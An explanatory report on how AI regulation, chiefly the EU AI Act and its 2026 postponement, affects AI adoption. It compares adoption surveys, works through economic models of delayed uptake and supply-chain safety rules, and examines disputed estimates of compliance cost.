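# AI regulation and AI adoption: what the evidence says about the trade-off

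## The question, the rules and how AI use is measured

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to limit the harm it can do, for example when an employer uses it to sort job applicants or a bank uses it to decide on loans. Many also want their firms, workers and public bodies to adopt AI quickly, because they expect it to raise productivity. The question of how far these two aims conflict is an old one for regulation in general, but it became pressing for AI when the European Union passed its general AI law, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and then postponed its most demanding duties in July 2026.

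Adoption is the use of AI by a firm, worker or public body, and diffusion is the spread of that use through an economy over time.

### Two claims about rules and uptake

Critics of regulation argue that rules raise the cost of using AI and delay it. A firm that wants to screen applicants with AI must pay for lawyers, testing and paperwork before it sees any benefit, and much of that cost is the same for a firm with thirty employees as for one with three thousand. Suppliers also have compliance costs, which they pass on in the price or avoid by staying out of the market. Unclear rules give firms good reason to wait, because they don't know what they will have to prove. On this view, the main loss is the uses that nobody tries, which don't appear in any company's accounts.

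Defenders of regulation argue that clear rules may encourage cautious buyers to adopt AI. A hospital cannot tell by looking at a diagnostic tool whether it works on the hospital's own patients. An employer cannot easily tell whether a hiring tool discriminates, yet may be held responsible under existing discrimination law if it does. Without AI rules, buyers therefore still face legal risk, and they don't know how large it is. The law could reduce this uncertainty by specifying what suppliers must test and document, and who is responsible for what.

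Both claims appear in the EU's own legislation. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act (the AI Omnibus), legislators repeated that the Act aims "to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. But they conceded that the compliance burden had turned out "heavier than expected" because of delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities and assessment bodies that firms would have to deal with. Critics can point to this burden, but defenders can reply that it grew because the EU had not yet resolved the uncertainty that the law was supposed to resolve.

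The claims are compatible, because one rule can both add cost and remove doubt. The balance may differ between a large bank and a small workshop, or between a rule's first year and its fifth.

### Developing AI and using it

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. Public debate often treats the two as one. Most economies buy far more AI than they develop, so their economic stake is mainly in using it. A rule that drives away AI start-ups may not affect adoption if local firms can buy the same tools from abroad, while a strict rule on users can slow adoption even in a country with no AI developers.

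AI development affects AI use through the products that reach the market. The Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market or whose systems' output people use in the EU, according to the law firm Cooley. If a developer in California delays a European launch, that limits what a firm in Lyon can use. But figures on venture capital, patents or the number of AI companies are evidence about development, and cannot by themselves show that insurers or bakeries use less AI.

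### Ways to regulate

"Regulation" covers instruments that work quite differently, and a finding about one of them need not carry over to another.

Rules differ partly in when they apply. Ex ante rules are duties that a company must meet before it sells or uses a system. Every company within their scope pays to comply, including those whose systems would never have hurt anybody, but buyers get some assurance in advance. Liability applies after the event, when whoever caused the harm pays for it. It costs companies little at the start, but nobody knows how large the bill could be until courts have decided some cases. Most countries combine the two.

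Rules also differ in scope. A general law applies the same duties across the economy, whereas sector-specific law adds AI requirements to existing rules for areas such as medical devices or banking. General laws leave fewer gaps but overlap with existing sector rules. Under the original AI Act, for example, a manufacturer of AI-enabled machines could face two sets of safety rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to a sector-specific approach. The European Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties for other products where sector law already gives the same protection.

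Regulation also varies in how binding it is. Light-touch regulation relies on existing law, guidance and voluntary standards, with few duties specific to AI; the United Kingdom has so far taken roughly this approach. The line between binding and voluntary rules is not sharp. Nobody has to follow the EU's harmonised technical standards, but a provider who does is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties. The delay to these standards mattered so much because, without them, each provider must work out alone what counts as, for instance, adequate robustness, and hope that the authorities agree. Binding duties can also be undemanding. Until July 2026 the AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy"; now they need only take measures to support its development, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by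 the law firm White & Case.

### The AI Act as the main strict example

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. At the top are banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Below them come high-risk systems, which carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk in two ways:

- It stands alone and serves a purpose in a listed area: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services (including credit), law enforcement, migration or justice.
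- It is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or is itself such a product.

A third tier carries only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. All other uses, including most drafting, coding and summarising in offices, carry almost no specific duties beyond AI literacy. Developers of general-purpose models, the large models on which many products are built, must follow separate rules.

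Which systems count as high-risk matters a good deal for uptake. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance. A provider may also judge that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed dropping the duty to register such systems in an EU database, but Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council kept a simplified version.

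Most of the obligations for high-risk systems fall on the provider. Articles 9 to 17 of the Act require a risk management system, checks on training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, a design that allows human oversight, adequate accuracy and security, and a quality management system. Before selling the system, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements.

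Deployers have fewer duties than providers, set out mainly in Article 26. They must follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs, and inform workers before using it on them. Public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders that score consumers' credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand. Under Article 25, a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or modifies it substantially, takes on the provider's duties, even if it didn't mean to.

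In early December 2026, the duties in the first four rows of the table apply, and those in the last two start later.

| Duties | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on the original list of practices; AI literacy (softened in July 2026) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Disclosure of chatbots, labelling of deepfakes; enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor | 2 August 2026 |
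| Ban on systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without consent; machine-readable marking of output by generative systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk duties, systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, the legislators completed it on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone duties would have begun. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to read this limited postponement as a general pause, and notes that the AI Office can now carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

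The high-risk duties have not been in force, so data up to 2026 can show at most what firms did in anticipation of them, not what the duties do once they apply. Through most of 2025 firms expected the duties to start in August 2026, but after November 2025 they had to guess the start date.

Anticipation of the Act could delay purchases or speed them up. Some firms may have put off buying a hiring tool, while others had a reason to hurry because the Act has a grace period. If one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the duties begin, further units of the same type stay exempt until the design changes significantly. The Act's costs are also likely to appear before its benefits. A firm pays its lawyers early, but it cannot yet buy a system that has gone through the new assessment, so the figures miss any confidence the assessment creates. Because of the grace period, even data from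 2028 will mix systems that meet the duties with systems that are exempt. Evidence on strict rules in force has to come largely from older laws, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

### Why adoption figures differ so much

Studies of AI regulation need a measure of adoption, and published measures for the same country can differ fourfold or more. Most of the difference comes from who is surveyed and what they are asked.

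In the United States, the official source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks among employers of all sizes. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It chose this wording to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions".

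The reported rate rose from roughly 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November, in the first survey with the new wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that the jump between the two series was 47% for professional services and 159% for manufacturing, which suggests that manufacturers were using AI mostly in the office. If the two series are plotted as one line, part of the apparent boom comes from the change in wording.

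The wording has since changed again. An executive order led the Census Bureau to ask from 19 October 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The consultancy Kent Applied tabulates the Bureau's results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share of employers using AI was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, which covered the two weeks to 4 October, then 24.2%, then 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November. This second change seems to have made little difference to the national rate.

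Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees once a year. It asks the person responsible for information technology whether the firm uses any of a list of named technologies, such as speech recognition or text generation, for any business purpose. The list had eight entries in 2025, the latest round with an EU-wide rate. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of firms used at least one that year, up from 8% in 2021. Only 4% used AI for production, so the measured adoption rate depends on which purposes are counted.

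The EU figure is also old. It dates from the first quarter of 2025, when the bans and the literacy duty had only just begun and no other part of the AI Act applied to firms. Use has probably grown a lot since. In Finland, the rate rose 17 percentage points in the year to spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). But Finland was already among the EU's leaders, so its rise is a poor guide to how much use grew across the EU. In a newer EU-wide opinion survey for the Commission, 42% of small, medium and mid-cap firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management", according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Algorithmic management includes scheduling and monitoring software that may contain no AI, so the 42% is not an update of Eurostat's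 20%.

The latest US rate of 25% and the EU's 20% are not directly comparable, because they were measured more than a year and a half apart and with questions that are not equivalent. Bick and colleagues used the relation between production use and any use across European countries to estimate that a question like Eurostat's would have found a US rate of 34% in early 2025. That is twice the rate the Census Bureau found with its broader question in November 2025. Leaving out the smallest American firms did not close the difference. Respondents probably remember more uses when they see a list of specific technologies than when they are asked a general question.

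Surveys of workers give even higher rates. In January and February 2026, 43% of US workers said yes when Bick and colleagues asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Such surveys count use that employers don't know about, but they miss AI that runs inside other software without workers noticing.

The highest figures come from executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in four countries, in which 69% of firms were using AI. The US rate was 78%, weighted by employment, which means roughly that 78% of employees work at a firm that uses AI. Allen attributes much of the gap between this rate and the Census figure to the weighting and to the makeup of the samples. Firms with 250 or more employees use AI most, and they are 0.9% of US firms but provide 56% of jobs.

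That can only be part of the explanation. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighting the Bureau's data by employment raises the rate from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Bick and colleagues suspect that large firms are overrepresented among the executives, and they note that executives answer questions about their personal use of AI before questions about their firm's use.

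| Source | What counts as use | Who answers | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | AI (now "Super Intelligence") in any business function, last two weeks | US employers of any size | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Eurostat | Any of eight named technologies, any purpose | EU firms with 10 or more employees | First quarter of 2025 | 20% |
| Eurostat | AI in production | EU firms with 10 or more employees | First quarter of 2025 | 4% |
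| Bick and colleagues | Generative AI for one's job | US workers | January–February 2026 | 43% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | AI in the firm, weighted by employment | US executives | November 2025 | 78% |

These rates don't measure how much a firm or worker uses AI. In Allen's figures for November 2025, 41% of US workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Bick and colleagues estimate that generative AI use accounts for 5.2% of all US working hours.

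This limitation matters for a study of regulation. Suppose an employer drops an AI tool for screening applicants because of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but keeps a chatbot for writing letters. The employer counts as an adopter both before and after. The Act could drive AI hiring tools off the market, and the headline adoption rate might barely move.

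## Economic models of when rules slow adoption and when they help it

Economic models can help explain why a rule would lead an employer to stop using AI to screen applicants but keep its chatbot. They can show what has to be true for a rule to slow adoption or speed it up, which often depends on a single assumption. They cannot show how large the effect is in practice, because they reduce each decision to a few numbers.

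### Waiting until the law is clear

Suppose a firm can spend 100 on an AI system and cannot get the money back. If the use stays legal, the system returns 130. If the government later bans the use, it returns only 40. The firm puts the chance of a ban at 0.3. (All these figures are invented.) Adopting now is worth

0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 40 − 100 = 3.

That is a gain, so the firm would go ahead if it had to decide today. But it can also wait a year, by which time the law will be settled. If the government bans the use, the firm has lost nothing. If the use stays legal, the firm invests then and gains 30. Discounted at 10% for the year's delay, waiting is worth

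0.7 × 30 / 1.1 ≈ 19.

So the firm waits. The difference of about 16 is the option value of waiting, which the firm would lose by committing too early.

Now suppose the use is certainly legal, but complying with the rules costs 10. Adopting now is worth 130 − 100 − 10 = 20, while adopting a year later would be worth only 18, so the firm adopts at once. It waited when the law was unclear, even though compliance then cost nothing.

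The firm would adopt at once under the clear rule at any compliance cost below 30, but it prefers the rule to the uncertainty only if the cost is below about 11. At a cost of 20, the rule speeds up adoption but leaves the firm worse off than before. A firm's dislike of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule reduces adoption.

Clear rules alone do not guarantee adoption. If the government announces a definite ban, the firm would lose 60 by investing, so it never adopts. When the rules were uncertain, there was at least a 70% chance that it would adopt a year later.

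A firm that can wait will delay adoption once the chance of a ban exceeds about 4%, even though it would accept a chance of up to one in three if it had to decide today.

The result depends on the firm being unable to undo the investment. If it could recover 94 of its 100 after a ban, it would adopt immediately despite the 0.3 chance of one. A firm with a monthly subscription to an office chatbot could cancel and lose little, but a hospital that has rebuilt its records system around a diagnostic tool would lose much more. Unclear rules should therefore hold back expensive, custom-built systems in sensitive areas much more than everyday office tools.

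The same reasoning applies to the timing of the AI Act. Its grace period works like a partial refund for early buyers. The effect of the postponement is less clear, because it lowers costs in the near term but may lead a firm that doesn't know what the duties will require in practice to wait longer. In the example, waiting two years to find out is still worth about 17, compared with 3 from adopting now.

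The example leaves out competitors, who may take the firm's customers while it waits, which would make waiting less attractive. Even so, Gans (2024) warns in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the mere prospect of regulation could delay AI adoption. Gans cites a fall in patents on medical implants when their makers faced a possible extension of liability.

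### Harms that come to light later

A government faces a similar choice on behalf of everyone when it decides how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful and be hard to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a model of this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. The model matters here because the debate on regulation tends to count any slowing of adoption as a loss.

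The model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a "disaster" will eventually reveal the harm, and some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. A more capable technology does more damage because people can do more harm by misusing it. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming.

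In the simplest case, where the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

Q<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)].

The left side is the gain today from producing Q<sub>N</sub> with the new technology instead of Q<sub>O</sub> with the old. On the right, μλη is the risk that a disaster strikes now and the sector cannot switch back. Here μ is the current belief that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that switching back is impossible. The bracket is the loss if that happens, which is the old technology's future output plus the future damage in excess of what the new technology produces. δ is damage relative to output, ρ is the discount rate, and g<sub>O</sub> and g<sub>N</sub> are the growth rates of the two technologies.

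Adoption should be gradual because sectors differ in δ. Sectors with little to lose pass the test early, and the others follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%. By their formula, it falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and 3% after forty.

Faster growth of the new technology raises the gain from switching, which favours faster adoption. But it also shrinks ρ − g<sub>N</sub>, which increases the lasting damage, and it puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years forfeits relatively little. If the damage exceeds what the technology produces, slower adoption is better once growth is fast enough. In the example, the old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6%, and almost 60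 if it grows at 3.8%.

These numbers depend heavily on the discount rate. A growth rate of 3.8% is so close to the 4% discount rate that lasting damage gets seven times the weight it has at 2.6% growth. With a discount rate of 8% and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives full adoption after about 26 years with slower growth and 17 with faster growth, so the order reverses. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that when damage is smaller than output, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though still in steps. The case for gradual adoption therefore holds up better than the claim that faster growth calls for slower adoption.

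Unregulated firms in this model adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the harm to others. They may also adopt in the wrong order, as when disinformation is profitable for a social media platform but bad for democracy. A uniform tax on use would slow all firms down without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider letting low-damage sectors choose whether to adopt and barring the rest until the risk has fallen. They call this a "regulatory sandbox", but it resembles the AI Act's list of high-risk uses more than it resembles supervised testing.

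All of this assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if society discovers harms only through use.

In Gans's model, adopting a risky technology early can be worthwhile because full use reveals whether the harm is real. For example, full use of a technology might bring a benefit of 1 per period and, with a chance of 0.3, a harm of 4. One period of use is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 on average, so a government that could never learn more would refuse it. But a government that learns from the first period can stop if the harm is real. There is a 0.7 chance that it isn't, in which case the government gains 1 in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that prospect is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 today. The trial is therefore worth 0.63 − 0.2 = 0.43 overall, and early adoption is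 worthwhile. If a laboratory could find out whether the harm is real in the same time, however, the government should wait, because it could have the 0.63 without the initial loss.

The trial is also worthwhile only because the government can stop. If it had to keep using the technology regardless of what it learned, full adoption would be worth −0.38. Gans concludes that when use is irreversible, an optimistic government should hold back somewhat, while a mildly pessimistic one may still want limited use to learn.

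Which account is right depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Other harms are easier to find in advance. A developer can test a hiring tool for bias on old applications, but can learn whether the tool changes who applies only once it is in use. The AI Act relies on both assessment before sale and monitoring in use.

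The policy advice differs less than the models do. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future research. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause in development. Supervised test schemes are one way to run such experiments.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Even buyers who know exactly what the law says may hesitate because they cannot tell a good AI product from a bad one. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives the example of DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and falsely claimed that its product could replace human legal expertise. Customers cannot easily predict how often such a product will make things up.

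In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to describe how trade can collapse when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose a good AI diagnostic tool is worth 100 to a clinic and costs 70 to supply, while a poor one is worth 5 and costs 10. Half the tools on offer are good, but clinics cannot tell which. A clinic will then pay at most the average value, 52.5, which doesn't cover the cost of a good tool, so the makers of good tools leave the market. Once clinics realise that only poor tools remain, they will pay no more than 5, and the makers of poor tools leave as well. No clinic adopts a tool, although the sale of a good one would benefit both clinic and maker.

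Suppose the government now requires a test that only good tools can pass, at a cost of 15 per tool sold. This raises the cost of supplying a good tool to 85. But clinics then know that any tool on sale is worth 100, so they buy, and the rule creates a market for the product.

Small changes to the example turn the same rule into a mere cost:

- Clinics can judge quality themselves, through a free trial or the experience of other clinics. Good tools then sell without the test, and the test only makes them dearer.
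- Most tools are already good. Once the share exceeds about 68%, clinics will pay enough to keep good suppliers in the market, even though some buyers are disappointed.
- The test costs more than 30, so even a good tool costs more than it is worth.
- Poor tools can pass too, because the test checks paperwork rather than performance. Clinics know no more than before, and every supplier pays more.
- Some buyers would be happy with a rough, cheap tool. A minimum standard takes it away from them.

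The argument holds only if the test measures what buyers care about and buyers believe the results. Experiments can show whether people trust a system more when rules govern it.

The case for a compulsory test is weaker if suppliers can show quality voluntarily. If a credible private laboratory offered the same test for 15, good suppliers would pay for it, and clinics would avoid tools without a certificate. Suppliers can also signal quality with a warranty, which is expensive to honour if the product is poor. Compulsion is easier to justify when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. An employer may be satisfied with a hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly, and would not pay extra for a certificate of fairness unless the law made the employer liable. A rule that protects those applicants may be worth having, but it will not necessarily make employers more willing to buy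 such tools.

### Rules along the supply chain

The clinic example has a single supplier for each tool. Many AI products have at least two. A large developer builds a general-purpose model, and a more specialised company adapts it for medicine or law. A rule that applies to one can change what the other does.

Qian and colleagues model one developer and two competing application firms. The application firms pay the developer to train its model further on their data, which improves their products, and pay again each time they use the further-trained model. The researchers compare three policies by their effect on consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay.

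In the model, policies that increase price competition, such as a duty to show full prices, help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices leave application firms with less to gain from a better product, so they may spend less on improving it. Subsidies for computing help consumers only when computing and data preparation costs are low. Policies that increase competition on quality, such as stopping misleading claims about what a product can do, always help consumers.

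That last finding supports rules that make quality visible. But such rules also reduce the application firms' profits. The model assumes exactly two of these firms, so it cannot show whether lower profits would keep others from entering. If lower profits did keep firms out, clinics and law firms might have better products but fewer to choose from.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak safety rule can leave a product less safe than no rule at all. Their paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

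In their model, the developer first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist then adds to both and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's AI model, for the specialist's finished product or for both. If either company gives up, neither earns anything.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a simpler game from an earlier version of Laufer and colleagues' paper, which leaves out performance. Revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, because adding more would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue.

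Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist makes all the safety investment itself, because it still earns a tiny profit and would earn nothing by quitting. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. A lower minimum can reduce safety further, and a minimum of 0.38 reduces it to 0.38. Below 0.375, the rule has no effect because the developer earns more by continuing to invest.

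| Minimum safety level | Safety reached | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the finished product | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the finished product | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the finished product | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model, 1 for the finished product | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule that applies only to the finished product raises safety but eliminates the specialist's profit. That matters for adoption because specialists are the companies that turn a general model into something a clinic can use.

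With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without a rule. They need a binding rule to achieve this because, if both only promised to invest more, the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had invested, and the developer would foresee this.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their model, if costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. Bargaining over how to split the revenue doesn't remove the problem. Regulating the developer alone never causes it.

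A minimum is "weak" here if it is no higher than the safety the companies would have reached anyway. Few regulators would write such a rule on purpose, but they could do so by accident if they set one minimum for many uses and some sectors already exceed it.

The finding also depends on the specialist being able to supply any safety the developer leaves out, which is doubtful for some risks. Laufer himself points out, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that a medical software company cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. If the specialist couldn't make up the shortfall, it would have to abandon the product and the developer would lose its revenue too, so the developer would have a reason to keep investing in safety.

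In this model, a weak rule can backfire only in markets where buyers already reward safety. Without a rule, companies invest in safety only because safer products earn more, which implies that buyers can recognise safety and will pay for it. Where safety is a hidden quality that buyers cannot recognise, companies may invest nothing in it, so a weak rule would have no investment to reduce.

Laufer stresses that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The AI Act has duties at both levels. Those for developers of general-purpose models already apply, but the high-risk duties do not yet. As far as the developers' duties concern safety, the EU is for now regulating mainly the upstream company, which does not backfire in the model. Once the high-risk duties begin, the risk of backfiring will depend on whether the developers' duties are strict enough to stop developers from leaving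 safety work to the companies that build on their models.

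## What compliance costs, and simulations of lost productivity

In the models, a firm adopts AI under a clear rule only if complying costs less than the firm gains from the system. Researchers have estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act, mostly before its text was final. Others have simulated how much productivity Europe would lose if rules kept people from using AI.

### How the cost estimates work

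Most of the euro figures in the debate come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission. Renda and colleagues split each duty into tasks, estimated the hours each task takes and multiplied them by an hourly wage of €32. For example, they estimated that preparing the technical file for an outside examination takes 150 hours and therefore costs €4,800. They then added the cost of purchases such as external data. Their estimates are for a hypothetical average system that costs €170,000 to develop.

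The European Commission used the same numbers in its own 2021 impact assessment but counted fewer of them.

| Requirement | Cost per system | How the Commission treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Supplier's cost |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Supplier's cost |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Supplier's cost |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | User's running cost |
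| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, because competent suppliers do this anyway |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 for the supplier |

Both then subtracted the cost of other work that companies would do without the law. This reduced Renda and colleagues' estimate to €18,629, or 11% of the development cost, and the Commission's to between €6,000 and €7,000. A critic of the law can therefore quote €29,000 and a defender €6,000 for the same system, even though both figures are based on the same hours and wages.

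For a firm that only uses a high-risk system, the direct cost is human oversight, which the Commission estimated at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of one employee's time. The firm may also bear some of its supplier's compliance costs through a higher price. A supplier with 100 customers can recover its €18,629 by charging each €186 more, but if it builds a system for a single client, that client may have to pay the whole sum.

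The researchers estimated the total cost to the economy by multiplying the cost per system by the size of the AI market and the share of systems that would be high-risk. Nobody knew that share. Renda and colleagues assumed 10%, which gave €347 million to €726 million for the EU in 2025. The Commission assumed 5% to 15%, which gave €100 million to €500 million. If the true share were 20%, Renda and colleagues' total would double.

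Some of the inputs look too low. Most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought AI specialists earn more than €32 an hour, and doubling that rate would add at least €11,000 to the €29,277 estimate. The study also leaves out external legal advice and does not estimate the value of the sales a company loses while it waits for certification. But the Commission argued that makers of sensitive systems would take more than average care even without the law, so the law would add less cost than the estimate suggests.

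### The cost of a new quality management system

The largest cost estimates are for the quality management system, the written procedures by which a company designs, tests and corrects its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 at the start and €71,400 a year afterwards. A company upgrading an existing system would pay €118,000 to €175,000 at the start. Compliance for later products would cost much less because they can use the same system.

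These numbers came from one expert on health software at Philips, who drew on experience with medical devices. Six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey found them the most realistic estimate. The quality system itself accounts for €80,000 to €160,000, and the rest pays for an information security system, staff training, outside audits and the paperwork for one product.

Many companies would not need the outside audits, because the Commission expected providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to check their own compliance. Without the audits and outside reviews, the first-year cost for the company with 100 employees falls from €264,000–€401,000 to €187,000–€287,000, which is still far more than €6,000.

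### How €31 billion became the headline

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, published a much larger estimate. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by the same team as the study, objects that Mueller probably took the study's cost of €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000, and applied that percentage to all AI investment. The arithmetic fits, since the higher of the study's two market forecasts totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most companies already do part of the work. With the study's assumptions on both points, the same forecast gives a cost of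 €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification.

Mueller also treated whole sectors, such as education and finance, as high-risk. CEPS pointed out that, in education, the proposal covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. According to Tech Monitor, the Commission called the €31 billion estimate "flawed", and the Center stood by it.

Mueller, in the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a typical smaller firm that "deploys" a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000, roughly the top of the range for a new quality system plus a year's upkeep. But the Act requires a quality system of providers, not of firms that only use systems they have bought. This is the more serious mistake for estimating effects on adoption, because it overstates the compliance cost for an employer that wants to buy a hiring tool by a factor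 of about fifty.

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE later estimated that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That number may come from Renda and colleagues, whose upper estimate for the whole world in 2025 is the same. If so, it is a global figure, more than four times their upper estimate for the EU.

### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

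In a hypothetical example, two companies sell the same hiring tool and each spends €100,000 a year on compliance. The larger company has 1,000 customers and needs €100 from each to cover the cost. The smaller one has 20 customers and needs €5,000 from each, which they won't pay if they can get the same tool more cheaply from the larger company.

The same thing happens to users. If the tool saves an employer €100 per hire and overseeing it costs €6,500 a year, the employer breaks even at 65 hires a year. An employer with 30 hires a year would lose €3,500 by using it, while one with 3,000 would gain €293,500. In practice, an employer with few hires would probably spend less time on oversight, so the cost is not entirely fixed.

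Renda and colleagues assumed that half of the set-up cost of a quality system is fixed and the other half grows with the number of staff. They treated the yearly upkeep as entirely fixed. Their formula gives these first-year costs for a company that has no quality system and brings one product to market:

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €168,000–237,000 | €168,000–237,000 |
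| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The Montreal Economic Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, uses the top of these ranges to argue that Canada should not copy the EU. In *The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation*, Bentata and Bouzou (2026) write that "just implementing the management system" could cost a one-person business €240,000 and a business with 100 employees €401,000. The smaller business would pay about 60 times as much per employee. They conclude that the Act keeps start-ups out and protects large companies.

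The numbers match the study, but they cover more than the management system. They include a year's upkeep, outside audits and the paperwork for a product, and they assume that the company starts with nothing. The factor of 60 also depends on the formula's assumptions. About €62,000 of the one-person company's €240,000 is the salary of a full-time employee who only maintains the quality system, and few one-person companies would hire one.

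Bentata and Bouzou also repeat Mueller's mistake about sectors, writing that any use of AI in a "high risk" sector carries the full burden. Their figures on investment and new AI companies measure AI development rather than use, and the gap they describe between Europe and the United States opened before the Act became law.

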